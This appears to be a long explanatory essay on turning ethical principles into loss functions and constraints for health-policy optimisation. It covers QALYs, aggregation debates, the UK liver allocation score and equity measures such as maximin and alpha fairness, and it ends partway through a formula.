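# Encoding ethical values as a loss function, and what quantifiable objectives cannot represent

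## How an ethical principle becomes something an optimiser can minimise

Optimisation is the search for the option in a set that scores lowest or highest on a numerical measure. Companies use it to plan delivery routes, and engineers use it to train machine-learning systems. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments drew on models that compared policies by the number of infections or hospital admissions expected under each. When such a comparison guides a decision, the choice of measure becomes a moral matter, because doing badly on something the measure leaves out does not worsen a policy's score. Some epidemiologists and ethicists have therefore tried to write ethical values into the measure itself. They have done this most explicitly for epidemic policy, using terms and weights that anyone can inspect.

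### Options, losses and constraints

A loss function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, called its loss, where lower is better. An optimiser is a procedure that searches the available options for the one with the lowest loss. Many authors instead describe an "objective" to maximise, which is equivalent to a loss with the sign changed. A constraint is a condition an option must meet to be considered, however low its loss. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) give the simple example of fitting a straight line to data. The options are all possible slopes and intercepts, the loss is the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data points, and there is no constraint.

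A policy choice has the same parts. An imaginary town of 100,000 people has an outbreak. Its health officer has a list of 2,000 people who have been near a case, and can quarantine them for one week, for two weeks, or not at all.

| Policy | Days in hospital, whole town | Days in quarantine, whole town |
|---|---|---|
| No quarantine | 1,000 | 0 |
| One week | 600 | 14,000 |
| Two weeks | 550 | 28,000 |

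If the loss counts only days in hospital, the optimiser chooses a two-week quarantine, even though the second week adds 14,000 days of confinement to prevent 50 days in hospital. These figures are imaginary, but the pattern is plausible. Jamrozik (2022), in *Public health ethics*, argues that many COVID-19 quarantines could have been shorter with minimal difference in risk, since fewer than one in five people exposed at home typically caught the virus, and most of those who did had symptoms or a positive test within a week.

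The officer can account for confinement in either of two ways. The first is to add a constraint that no policy may use more than 20,000 days of quarantine. This rules out two weeks and makes one week the best remaining option. The second is to add a term to the loss. If 100 days of quarantine count as much as one day in hospital, the three losses are 1,000, 740 and 830, and one week is again the best option.

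Treating an ethical value as a constraint can give the same result as making it the objective, but the two work differently. A constraint is either met or not, and it doesn't rank the options that meet it. As Laufer and colleagues point out, a developer who must include a minimum number of rent-stabilised flats, and who otherwise maximises profit, will tend to build exactly the minimum. They also describe a city that can either let private bus firms maximise profit while guaranteeing some access to poor neighbourhoods, or have a public agency maximise access within a budget. Both versions account for access and money, but the resulting bus services may be very different. Making a value the only objective can also be a mistake, since a carmaker that cared only about safety would build a car that never moved.

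### The four principles

In medicine, the principles to be encoded usually come from a list that the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of risky experiments on pathogens, summarises them as autonomy (respecting people's own choices), non-maleficence (not harming others), beneficence (promoting others' well-being) and justice (sharing benefits and burdens fairly). The principles can conflict, and Beauchamp and Childress accept that someone must then balance them. The list doesn't include a rate for trading one principle against another, which an optimiser needs unless constraints settle every conflict.

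In *Integrating ethics into infectious disease modelling*, Zachreson, Miller and Savulescu (2025) treat the four principles as foundational for public health as well. In *Ethical considerations in infectious disease modelling for public health policy*, Silva, Del Valle and Plank (2025) are more doubtful. They argue that the principles arose mainly from treating individual patients, and that public health must adjust them or perhaps use others. Both groups agree that the balance between the principles shifts in public health. A clinician generally may not treat a competent patient who refuses, even when refusing harms the patient's health. In *Ethical frameworks should be applied to computational modelling of infectious disease interventions*, Zachreson, Savulescu and colleagues (2024) observe that public health may instead put large-scale benefit and its fair distribution first, even when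 this seriously restricts liberty.

Part of the reason is that one person's behaviour changes other people's risk. Staying at home can be a net loss for each individual but a net gain if everybody does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Health Ethics* adds two differences: public health sets its goals for populations, so it has to work with totals, and it relies heavily on the power of government. Totals are easy to put into a loss function. Government power makes it dangerous to neglect autonomy, because the policy with the lowest loss may be enforced with fines.

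### From principle to number

Before any principle is encoded, somebody draws up the list of policy options. This list matters because a loss function can select only from the policies on it, whatever values the function encodes. Silva and colleagues note that models of school closure typically compare open schools with closed ones, which leaves out staggered reopening, closure for some ages only, or shutting hospitality venues while the schools stay open.

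The next step is to choose outcomes that stand for the principle. In *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*, Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe a program they built to advise on hard medical cases. They represented beneficence mainly by a treatment's effect on the patient's life expectancy and quality of life. They represented autonomy as a value between 0 and 1, which the program computes from facts such as whether the patient has the capacity to decide and has reached the age of majority. Those facts bear on whether a patient's choice should count, but respecting that choice involves more than establishing them. The pilot did not include justice.

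Stand-ins of this kind can sometimes be checked. *Optimizing vaccine site locations while considering travel inconvenience and public health outcomes* describes an optimiser whose health term combines vaccination targets with a priority score based on commuting patterns. Its designers raised the weight on that term to see whether the number of infections averted also rose. They could run this test because infections can be counted separately from the health term. There is no comparable count of autonomy, so a stand-in for it cannot be checked this way.

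An outcome also needs a unit. In *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling of infectious disease*, Zarebski, Tellioglu and colleagues (2025) measure both the disease and the side effects of a vaccine in expected days in hospital, so that the two can be added together. This unit is convenient, but it oddly means that a patient who dies on the second day adds less to the loss (two) than one who goes home well after three weeks (twenty-one), and a person who dies at home adds nothing.

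The modeller then adds up across people. In the imaginary town, the 14,000 days of quarantine might be spread across households throughout the town or fall on the tenants of a few crowded tower blocks, and the total would be the same. Card and Smith (2020) point out in *On Consequentialism and Fairness* that any rule which turns many people's welfare into one number will give the same score to some very different distributions. A modeller can add a penalty for inequality, but must then decide which inequalities count. Card and Smith also doubt that anyone can yet measure well-being in a way that allows fair comparison between people. Counting days in hospital avoids that difficulty by ignoring what those days are like for the patient.

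Days in hospital and days in quarantine are still different things, so the terms need a common scale. The officer's rate of 100 to 1 is one solution. Another, which Zarebski and colleagues use, is to rescale each term so that its lowest value among the options becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

rescaled value = (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

For the town, the hospital terms become 1, 0.11 and 0, and the quarantine terms 0, 0.5 and 1. With equal weights the losses are 0.5, about 0.31 and 0.5, so one week is best. Suppose we add a fourth option that hardly anyone would want, confining all 100,000 residents for two weeks, with 1.4 million days of quarantine and 500 days in hospital. On the new scales, one week scores 0.2 for hospital and 0.01 for quarantine, an average of 0.105. Two weeks scores 0.1 and 0.02, an average of 0.06, so it is now best. The extreme option scores far worse,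 at 0.5, but including it stretches the quarantine scale so much that 14,000 days adds only 0.01 to the quarantine term. Zarebski and colleagues take their range over every possible level of vaccination, which is less arbitrary than a hand-picked list, but the range still helps determine what a given weight means.

The last step is to choose the weights. A weighted sum multiplies each value's term by a weight and adds the results to give a single loss. When the terms are in natural units, the weights set an exchange rate between them. In the town, two weeks of quarantine is the best policy if a day in hospital is as bad as more than 280 days of quarantine. No quarantine is best if the figure is below 35, and one week is best in between. Better epidemiology would make the figures in the table more accurate, but it could not determine the right exchange rate.

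One way to set the weights on ethical principles is to ask people for them. Page (2012), in *The four principles*, tried this with 94 first-year psychology students in Australia. The students compared principles two at a time, and a standard procedure turned their answers into weights that sum to 1. Non-maleficence averaged 0.25 and the others between 0.12 and 0.16. Individual students differed much more. One gave non-maleficence 0.48, while another gave it 0.07 and gave confidentiality 0.47. The weights also showed no significant correlation with the same students' verdicts on four medical dilemmas. Some of that may be noise, since the comparisons were far less consistent than the method recommends. Even so, the results are poor support for the idea that people have stable weights that a modeller could measure.

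Page's study used six principles because Page had separated confidentiality and truth-telling from autonomy. Together, the three have a weight of 0.44, well above that of non-maleficence. The number of terms a modeller divides a principle into can therefore matter as much as how highly people value it.

A modeller who dislikes naming an exchange rate can use a constraint instead, but setting it still requires a value judgement. A ceiling of 20,000 quarantine days implies that any further day of quarantine is unacceptable, whatever it would save, and someone has to justify choosing 20,000 rather than 30,000.

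### Four ways to trace contacts

Zachreson and colleagues offer a hypothetical case in which the clash between values is easy to see. A model compares four systems for finding people who have been near an infected person:

- no contact tracing;
- voluntary telephone interviews with health officials;
- a voluntary app that logs contacts anonymously and keeps the data on the user's own device, sharing them with agencies only after a positive test;
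- a compulsory device that sends everyone's location to agencies continuously.

Suppose the burden of disease falls at each step down the list. The model also measures the amount and detail of personal information that reaches the agencies, which rises at each step, so no system is better than another on both counts. An optimiser with only disease in its loss returns compulsory tracking, and one with only privacy returns no tracing. With both terms, the result depends on how they are weighted. Zachreson and colleagues also allow the model to report the two quantities without weighting them. Decision makers then choose the balance, and they at least know which values the model covered.

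The example is simpler than a real case would be. The last system collects more data than the app, and nobody may decline it. A count of personal information captures only the first difference. If every resident volunteered to carry the tracking device, the count and the loss would be the same as under compulsion. Requiring participation to be voluntary would rule out the compulsory device and leave the app as the remaining option that performs best on disease. Zachreson and colleagues allow for such constraints, which may come from social norms and the details of a situation, but warn that they are often difficult to model.

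### What a loss over outcomes assumes

A loss function that scores outcomes is consequentialist in form, whatever its weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines consequentialism as the view that whether an act is right depends only on consequences. Card and Smith write it as a procedure: list the possible actions, work out all the consequences of each, assign each result a value, and take the action with the highest value. Negating the value turns this procedure into loss minimisation. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) accordingly calls consequentialism the most straightforward of the major ethical traditions to implement on a computer.

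The main rival to consequentialism is deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong (or obligatory) regardless of their consequences. Card and Smith represent it as constraints on the set of actions. Choosing between a loss term and a constraint is therefore sometimes a choice between moral theories. If violations of a right are a term in the loss, the optimiser will violate one person's right whenever that prevents two similar violations elsewhere. A constraint that forbids violating the right prevents this.

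Some philosophers argue that any plausible moral theory can be rewritten as a form of consequentialism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dispute without settling it. Even if they are right, each outcome would have to be described in enough detail to include who did what to whom and whether doing so broke a promise. Epidemic models leave out this information because they describe outcomes in infections and hospital days.

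Welfarism is the view that only people's well-being matters when ranking outcomes. Bramble, in *Welfarism*, describes it as what one adds to consequentialism to get utilitarianism, and distinguishes a pure kind, which counts only levels of well-being, from an impure kind, which also counts facts about well-being such as how evenly it is spread. A loss with a term for inequality can therefore still be welfarist in the impure sense. A loss that counts only days in hospital is narrower than either kind, because it leaves out most of what makes a life go well.

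The privacy term in the contact-tracing case could treat privacy as valuable in itself or only for its effect on well-being. Suppose an agency stores a resident's movements, but nobody ever opens the file and the resident never thinks about it. On many accounts of well-being the resident is no worse off, so a welfarist would count no loss. Bramble quotes the philosopher Simon Keller's challenge to anyone who does count one: why make some people worse off to uphold a value that, in this case, does nobody any good? The usual answer is that freedom and similar goods seem to matter even when they bring no comfort. A modeller who accepts this answer can count the files, while one who sides with Keller has to estimate how much distress, embarrassment or misuse they will cause, which is much harder.

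## Burden: adding up harm across people

Aggregate burden is the total harm in a population, regardless of who bears it. It is the easiest value to encode in an epidemic model because the model already forecasts infections, so the modeller only has to multiply them by the risk of hospital admission or death. The modeller must still choose a unit of harm, and the choice can change which people an optimiser protects.

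### One epidemic in several units

Infections, deaths and days in hospital are counts. Life-years lost are deaths multiplied by the years each person would otherwise have lived. Nishiura, Ejima and colleagues used life-years in *Cost-effective length and timing of school closure during an influenza pandemic* (2014), which models one million people with the age structure of Japan. They assumed that influenza kills 1 in 100,000 infected children, 10 in 100,000 infected adults aged 20 to 59, and 500 in 100,000 infected people aged 60 or over. They took the three groups' remaining life expectancies to be 65, 45 and 15 years.

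If the loss counts deaths, an infection in an elderly person weighs 500 times as much as one in a child. If it counts life-years, the elderly person's infection weighs about 115 times as much (500 × 15 = 7,500, against 1 × 65 = 65). The model also forecasts how many people in each group will catch the virus if schools stay open. Multiplying each group's infections by the expected harm per infection gives its burden in deaths or life-years.

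| | Children | Young adults | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections | 103,242 | 66,156 | 3,142 |
| Deaths | 1.0 | 6.6 | 15.7 |
| Life-years lost | 67 | 298 | 236 |

A hypothetical programme can prevent a tenth of the infections in one age group, with any effect on the other groups ignored. Given the same epidemiology, an optimiser would choose children if the loss counts infections, the elderly if it counts deaths, and young adults if it counts life-years.

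None of these units distinguishes a mild illness from a miserable one. The quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is meant to do this by multiplying each year of life by a weight that is 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. Researchers often get the weights from surveys. If people value seven healthy years the same as ten years with some condition, that condition has a weight of 0.7.

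Suppose every influenza infection means one week at half of full health. That is a loss of 0.5 × 7/365, or just under 0.01, of a QALY per infection, and about 1,650 QALYs over 172,540 infections. Deaths account for about 600 more, if each lost year would have been healthy. Children now bear the largest share of the burden, so the optimiser would select them again.

The disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY, measures harm instead of benefit, so a loss function can use it directly. It adds the years lost to early death to a weighted count of the years lived with a condition. The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. Someone who lives for five years with a condition weighted 0.3 and then dies 20 years early accounts for 1.5 + 20 = 21.5 DALYs. Early editions of the Global Burden of Disease study, which made the unit widely known, also gave more weight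 to a year in young adulthood than to a year in infancy or old age. The 2010 edition dropped this age weighting.

### Do quality weights undervalue disabled people?

Two patients need the same life-saving treatment, and each would live for another 20 years with it. One uses a wheelchair, and the survey weight for that patient's condition is 0.8. Saving this patient gains 16 QALYs and saving the other gains 20, so an optimiser with only one treatment would always choose the patient who can walk. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues describe lower priority for disabled people as a side effect of quality adjustment. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy in 1987, because a person who has the bad luck to be disabled then has a weaker claim to treatment as a result.

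Defenders of the QALY reply that the weights measure states of health, not the worth of the people in them, and that they are needed to show why disability is worth preventing or curing. If a year in a wheelchair counts as 1, the two patients are equal, but a treatment that restored the ability to walk would gain no QALYs. Peter Singer and colleagues also argued in 1995 that people who didn't know whether they would be disabled would choose the rule that produced the most QALYs, since it would give them the best prospects overall.

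That argument depends on the weights being right, and there is reason to doubt them. People who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than the general public does when imagining the same condition. Better surveys could reduce this error, but any weight below 1 still gives the disabled patient lower priority.

One alternative is to count every added year of life as 1 and to use quality weights only for improvements in years the patient would have lived anyway. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organisation that assesses the value of drugs, reports such a measure alongside the QALY. It treats the two patients equally and still counts restoring the ability to walk as a benefit. But it also gives the same score to a drug that adds ten healthy years and one that adds ten years of severe pain. The QALY uses one number both for how much a cure would help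 and for how much it matters to keep someone alive, and many people think these should be measured separately.

### What adding requires

Harms can be added meaningfully only if the numbers show how much worse one harm is than another. Suppose a health officer grades mild cases as 1, moderate cases as 2 and severe cases as 3. Two moderate cases add up to 4, which is worse than one severe case. But if the grades only rank cases by severity, the officer could equally have used 1, 2 and 10, which would make one severe case much worse than two moderate ones. To add the grades, the officer needs a scale on which the step from moderate to severe is a definite multiple of the step from mild to moderate.

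The numbers must also be comparable between people. Suppose Ana rates a week in quarantine as a harm of 4 and Ben rates a fever as a harm of 6, each on a private scale. If Ana's numbers only compare her own experiences with one another, we can double them all without changing the information they contain. But the quarantine is then a harm of 8, which makes it the worse of the two. Adler's *Social Welfare Functions and Health Policy* states the general principle that a ranking of outcomes should not change when we replace one measure of well-being with another that contains the same information. A social welfare function is a rule that ranks outcomes by everyone's well-being levels, and the utilitarian version adds the levels up. Adler concludes that no social welfare function can work with a theory of well-being that rejects comparisons between people.

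A modeller who adds up harm in life-years assumes that equal numbers of years are equally bad to lose. This is an ethical claim, not a measurement, although life-years appear to avoid both problems because a year is the same length for everyone.

Adding up harms also implies that enough small harms outweigh a grave one, however accurately each is measured. If a grave harm counts as G and a small one as s, this happens once the number of small harms exceeds G ÷ s. In the influenza example, a week of flu for about 6,800 people outweighs the death of a child.

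### One man in pain and a million viewers

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this implication in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, Jones has had an accident at a television station and is trapped under equipment that is giving him very painful electric shocks. To free him, the staff would have to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and waiting won't make his injury worse. Scanlon thinks they should free Jones at once, however many people are watching.

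On Scanlon's theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and each person can object to a principle only on their own behalf. Jones can object to an hour of agony, and each viewer can object to missing a quarter of an hour of football. Nobody suffers the viewers' combined loss, so nobody can raise it as an objection.

Alastair Norcross, a utilitarian, argued against views like this in *Comparing Harms* (1997), replying that most people already accept such trades. A lower national speed limit would save lives, and its main drawback would be inconvenience to many drivers, yet few people think governments must impose one. Those who side with Scanlon can answer that each driver gets the convenience and takes a small risk in return, whereas Jones is certain to suffer. Most epidemic policy is more like the speed limit, because when officials choose a policy,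 nobody knows who will die. A policy is closer to Jones's case when the grave harm falls on people officials can identify in advance, such as the residents of a care home they seal off.

Norcross also relies on a chain of comparisons. Preventing many mutilations seems to matter more than preventing one death. Preventing a much larger number of broken legs seems to matter more than preventing those mutilations, and so on down to headaches. If every step is right, and "matters more" carries over from one step to the next, then preventing enough headaches matters more than preventing one death. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to find a step where no number of the lesser harms outweighs the greater ones, or deny that "matters more" carries over.

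In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve defends a compromise in which small harms can together outweigh a larger one, but only if each is serious enough compared with it. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the larger harm, and officials can spare one person a harm of 100, ten people a harm of 20 each, or a hundred people a harm of 4 each. They should help the ten rather than the one, because 20 passes the threshold and the total is 200. They should help the hundred rather than the ten, because 4 is a fifth of 20 and the total is 400. But they should help the one rather than the hundred, because 4 is too small to count against 100.

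No loss function can reproduce these three verdicts. Helping the ten would need a lower loss than helping the one, helping the hundred a lower loss than helping the ten, and helping the one a lower loss than helping the hundred. Neither more data nor a better unit would help, because the verdicts form a cycle. Some philosophers take this as a reason to reject the compromise. Others think the compromise matches what most people believe about such cases, and that the problem is expecting one fixed ranking.

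Scanlon's verdict about Jones is easier to encode by itself. A modeller could add a constraint that nobody may be left in severe pain for other people's entertainment, but would then have to set a threshold for severe pain, and enough viewers' enjoyment could still outweigh pain just below it. The modeller could instead cap the total weight of the viewers' losses below the weight of Jones's pain, but then, oddly, one more viewer's loss would count for almost nothing merely because millions of others are missing the match too. A modeller who is unsure can at least check whether the result depends on small harms. It does in the influenza example, where leaving out the weeks of illness moves the imaginary programme from children to young adults.

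### The UK liver score

The UK has used a measure of aggregate benefit to decide who is offered a donated liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* describes the system that this public body introduced in 2018, which it expected to increase the life-years gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list. For most adults it ranks patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as follows:

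score = expected survival over five years with this liver − expected survival over five years on the waiting list

The patient with the highest score gets the offer. Before the scheme launched, its developers simulated several rules on past data. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that the developers compared rules based on survival without a transplant, survival after one, and the difference between the two. The rule based on the difference performed best when judged by deaths on the waiting list and patients' life-years.

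The five-year limit has a large effect on who comes first. A patient of 30 might live for 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a patient of 65 might live for 1 year without and 12 with. The younger patient gains 32 years and the older one 11. If we count only the first five years, the younger patient gains 2 years and the older one 4, so the liver goes to the older patient.

The real predictions show the same pattern. Among patients assessed at the Scottish transplant unit, those aged 60 or over had a median predicted survival of 263 days without a transplant and 1,599 days with one. For those aged 25 to 49, the medians were 861 and 1,573 days. Predicted survival with a transplant is almost the same in both groups because predictions are capped at five years. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon a patient would die without a transplant.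 The argument for replacing the previous system was that the new score would also account for survival after a transplant.

The developers chose five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. A patient group warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that this limit would underestimate the benefit to younger people. BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* later reported that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60.

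The scheme may still have saved lives. Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in its first two years, but the longer record is less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list was 10% to 11% before the launch and has ranged from 6% to 12% across the periods since. The pandemic disrupted some of those years. The scheme also replaced regional offering with national offering, and Narayanan and colleagues suspect that this may account for some of the benefit.

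In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations jointly ask for more emphasis on years gained after the fifth, now that more data exist. Longer follow-up would bring the score closer to its stated aim, but it would not establish whether a liver should go to the person who would gain the most years or the person who would die soonest, which is a question about values. In the example above, a score without the limit would give the liver to the 30-year-old, and the 65-year-old would probably die within a year.

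The score also counts only survival. Some patients have symptoms that make life miserable without bringing death much closer. One such patient, quoted in the joint statement, described an itch so constant that sleep was almost impossible. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) puts many of these patients on a separate list, ranked mainly by waiting time instead of by the score. For each liver that reaches this stage, the algorithm selects that list with a probability of 10%, roughly the list's share of new registrations. This reserves some livers for these patients without anyone having to decide how many years of itching are as bad as losing a year of life.

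The same policy document, which took effect in October 2025, still ranks most patients by the benefit score, but this is due to change. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the draft of an official review, reports that the reviewers recommended a score based on need that includes quality of life, no unadjusted use of age, and an appeals process. The charity, which represents people with the liver disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, welcomed this but agreed with the reviewers that there is a lack of validated tools for measuring quality of life in these patients. Manas (2025), the medical director for transplantation, wrote in the *Medical Director Bulletin* for December 2025 and January 2026 that the review was complete and that implementation would follow.

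### Cost as a stand-in for need

In an older American case, health systems measured patients' need in dollars, which are easy to add and compare between people but were the wrong unit. They used an algorithm to pick out patients with complex needs for extra care, and it ranked patients by predicted healthcare costs. Obermeyer and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Black patients had poorer access to care, so less money was spent on them at a given level of illness, and the algorithm treated the lower spending as lower need.

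*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* classes this as label bias, meaning a model learns to predict a biased stand-in for the thing its designers care about. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to the summary in *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service*. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that the figures come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre. Other uses of such tools may differ. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the error because they had records of the patients' illnesses as well as their costs. They then developed a corrected algorithm whose predictions were fairer and more accurate.

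## Equity: formulas for a fair distribution

Aggregate burden doesn't show who bears the harm, so a loss function needs another term for how the harm is distributed. Equality, meaning how small the differences between people are, is the easiest to measure. Equity is the absence of unjust differences, which is harder to establish because calling a difference unjust requires an argument about what people are owed. Silva and colleagues note that more Canadians than Australians get frostbite each year, and that this isn't an injustice. They contrast it with the poorer clinical outcomes of Aboriginal people in Australia, which they attribute to systemic racism and a disregard for local knowledge.

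A formula can measure a difference between groups, but it can't establish whether the difference is unjust. Suppose one region has 40 more cases of frostbite per 100,000 people than another because it is colder, and one ethnic group has 40 more deaths per 100,000 than another because hospitals turn its members away. The gap is 40 in both cases. A modeller who wants the loss to reflect injustice has to decide which groups and outcomes to compare and which differences to ignore. Even then, the many formulas for scoring the remaining differences can rank the same policies differently.

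An imaginary agency must choose among three policies that affect two groups of equal size. The table gives each group's average well-being, on a scale that allows comparison between the groups.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Total | Lower level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 4 | 13 | 4 | 5 |
| Q | 6 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

An agency that maximises the total chooses P, but it would be indifferent between P and a policy that gave both groups 6.5, because both total 13. Economists usually require an equity-sensitive function to rank the even split higher. Under this requirement, called the Pigou–Dalton condition, moving well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if none is lost and their positions are not reversed.

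### Distance from equal shares

If the agency minimises the gap, it chooses R. The best-known measure of this kind is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

Gini = sum of the gaps between every pair ÷ (number of groups × total)

This gives 5 ÷ (2 × 13) = 0.19 for P, 0.02 for Q and 0 for R. *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) describes several alternatives. The relative range is the gap between the highest and lowest levels, divided by the mean. The Hoover index is the fraction of the total that would have to be redistributed to make everyone equal. All of these measures are 0 for R, so the choice between them makes no difference here.

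Such measures suit an egalitarian who thinks it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others, but they are less suitable for someone mainly concerned with the people at the bottom. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, object that a measure of inequality can rate a transfer among millionaires as highly as one that helps the very poor. Suppose four people have levels of 1, 3, 100 and 102. Moving one unit from the person at 3 to the person at 1 lowers the Gini coefficient by the same amount as moving one unit from the person at 102 to the person at 100.

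### Priority for the worse-off

Maximin ranks options by the level of the worst-off group, so it selects Q. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that a fair society is one people would agree to without knowing their own place in it. He thought they would choose the society whose worst-off members fare best. He meant the principle for a society's basic institutions and for goods that any rational person would want, such as income and liberties, so applying it to well-being under a single health policy goes well beyond what he intended.

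Maximin can require spending most of a budget on one person who gains little from it. Suppose a hospital has a budget of 110 for eleven patients. Each unit of money buys one unit of well-being for ten of them, but only a hundredth of a unit for the eleventh, who has an incurable disease. Maximin requires spending 100 on the eleventh patient and 1 on each of the others, so that everyone ends up at 1. If the hospital may spend no more than 50 on any patient, the eleventh reaches only 0.5. Giving each of the others 0.5 then satisfies maximin as well as giving them more would, even though it leaves half the budget unspent.

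Leximax avoids this waste. It maximizes the lowest level first, then the second lowest, and so on. Under leximax, the hospital would spend the remaining 60 on the other ten patients, who would reach 6 each. But leximax also means that no gain to people higher up can compensate for a loss at the bottom. If the only alternative to P were a policy that gave both groups 4.1, leximax would rank that policy above P, even though it takes 4.9 units from group A to give group B 0.1.

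Prioritarianism is the less extreme view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Derek Parfit, who named the view, compared it to people finding it harder to breathe at high altitudes. They would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down, and in the same way a prioritarian cares about how badly off people are, not how they compare with others. A prioritarian function transforms each person's well-being using a curve that always rises but gets flatter, then adds up the results. If the curve is the square root, raising someone from 4 to 5 adds 0.24, while raising someone from 9 to 10 adds 0.16. Policy P still scores highest, at 5, against 4.79 for Q and 4.47 for R, because the square root gives only modest extra weight to the worse-off.

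Alpha fairness is a family of such functions with an adjustable amount of priority. Network engineers use it to share bandwidth, and economists know the same formula from the work of Anthony Atkinson. For a well-being level u, it adds up

u^(1 − α) ÷ (1 − α), or log u when α = 1

At α = 0 the formula is the plain total, and as α increases it approaches maximin. At α = 1, ranking by the sum of logarithms is the same as ranking by the product of the levels. The products are 36 for P, 33 for Q and 25 for R, so P ranks first. At α = 2 the scores are −0.361, −0.348 and −0.400, so Q ranks first. Q overtakes P at an α of about 1.54. No value of α selects R, since both groups do better under Q.

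Chen and Hooker complain that α has no clear meaning outside the formula, but it can at least be explained to a decision maker. Adler, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *How to Balance Lives and Livelihoods in a Pandemic*, point out that if one person is half as well off as another, the same small benefit counts 2^α times as much when it goes to the worse-off person. That is twice as much at α = 1 and four times as much at α = 2. The agency can decide which of these weights it finds reasonable, although people may well disagree.

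Oddly, the formula at α = 1 also gives two groups at 6 each the same score as P, and as one group at 360 and the other at 0.1, because the product is 36 in all three cases. At α = 2, a distribution can match the score of two groups at 6 only if the worse-off group stays above 3, but there is still no limit on how well off the other group may be.

Threshold rules use a parameter in units of well-being instead. Hooker and Williams (2012) built on a two-person rule that Williams and Cookson had suggested in 2000. It gives priority to everyone whose level is within some distance Δ of the lowest. For two groups:

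score = total, if the gap is at least Δ

score = 2 × lower level + Δ, if the gap is smaller

With Δ = 3, the scores are 13 for P, 14 for Q and 13 for R, so Q wins. With Δ = 1, they are 13, 12 and 11, so P wins. P and Q tie at Δ = 2. The idea is to help the worst-off until doing so reduces total well-being too much.

Williams and Cookson also proposed the reverse rule, which maximises the total until the gap reaches Δ and then switches to maximin. Under this rule, a larger Δ means less concern for equity, and P overtakes Q when Δ reaches 3.5. Readers therefore need to know which rule a modeller used as well as the value of Δ.

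With three or more groups, the Hooker–Williams score can stay the same even when a group near the bottom becomes better off. If Δ is 3 and the groups are at 5, 5 and 9, raising one of the groups at 5 to 7 doesn't change the score, because the rule counts anyone within 3 of the bottom as if they were at the bottom. Chen and Hooker address this by maximising a sequence of functions that give priority to the worst-off group, then the next, and so on.

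### Levelling down

R scores better than Q on every measure of inequality, although both groups are better off under Q. Levelling down means reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off while nobody gains. R is an especially bad case because the worse-off group loses too. Parfit used levelling down as an objection to egalitarianism. If inequality is bad in itself, blinding everyone who can see would be in one way better, even though it would not help the blind.

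The egalitarian philosopher Larry Temkin accepts this implication and denies that it is absurd. He thinks an outcome can be worse in some respect without being worse for anyone, as when wicked people fare better than good ones. Egalitarians can also say that R is fairer than Q but worse overall, because equality is not the only thing that matters. This reply is less useful to an agency whose loss contains only the gap, because that loss includes no other value that could outweigh equality.

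The agency could instead rule out any option that is worse for everyone than some other option, then choose the most equal of those that remain. The first step applies the Pareto principle, which says that if everyone is better off under one option than another, the first is better. R is ruled out because everyone is better off under Q, and the gap measure then selects Q over P. That result seems right, but small changes to the example create problems for this method.

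Suppose a new policy gives both groups 5.5. Group B's level is the same as under Q, so the policy is not worse for everyone and survives. It then ranks first on the gap measure, although group A loses half a unit and nobody gains. The stricter Pareto axiom that Adler uses would eliminate it, because that axiom also ranks one option above another when some people gain and nobody loses. But a policy that gives both groups 5.51 survives even this test, because group B gains 0.01 while group A loses 0.49. In a population of millions, almost every policy is better for somebody, so the test would eliminate very few.

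The restriction can also make the agency's choice between two policies depend on a third that it doesn't choose. If only P and R are available, neither is worse for everyone, and the agency chooses R because its gap is smaller. Suppose policy S is added, which gives group A 5.1 and group B 11. S is better than R for both groups, so the restriction rules out R. The gap is 5 under P and 5.9 under S, so the agency now chooses P. No loss function that scores each policy separately can produce both choices, because R would need a lower loss than P in the first choice but not in the second.

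It is safer to use a score that improves whenever any group gains and nobody loses. Prioritarian functions have this property, so they never level down. A penalty on the gap can have it too, if the penalty is small enough. For two groups, subtracting m times the gap from the total gives

(1 + m) × lower level + (1 − m) × higher level

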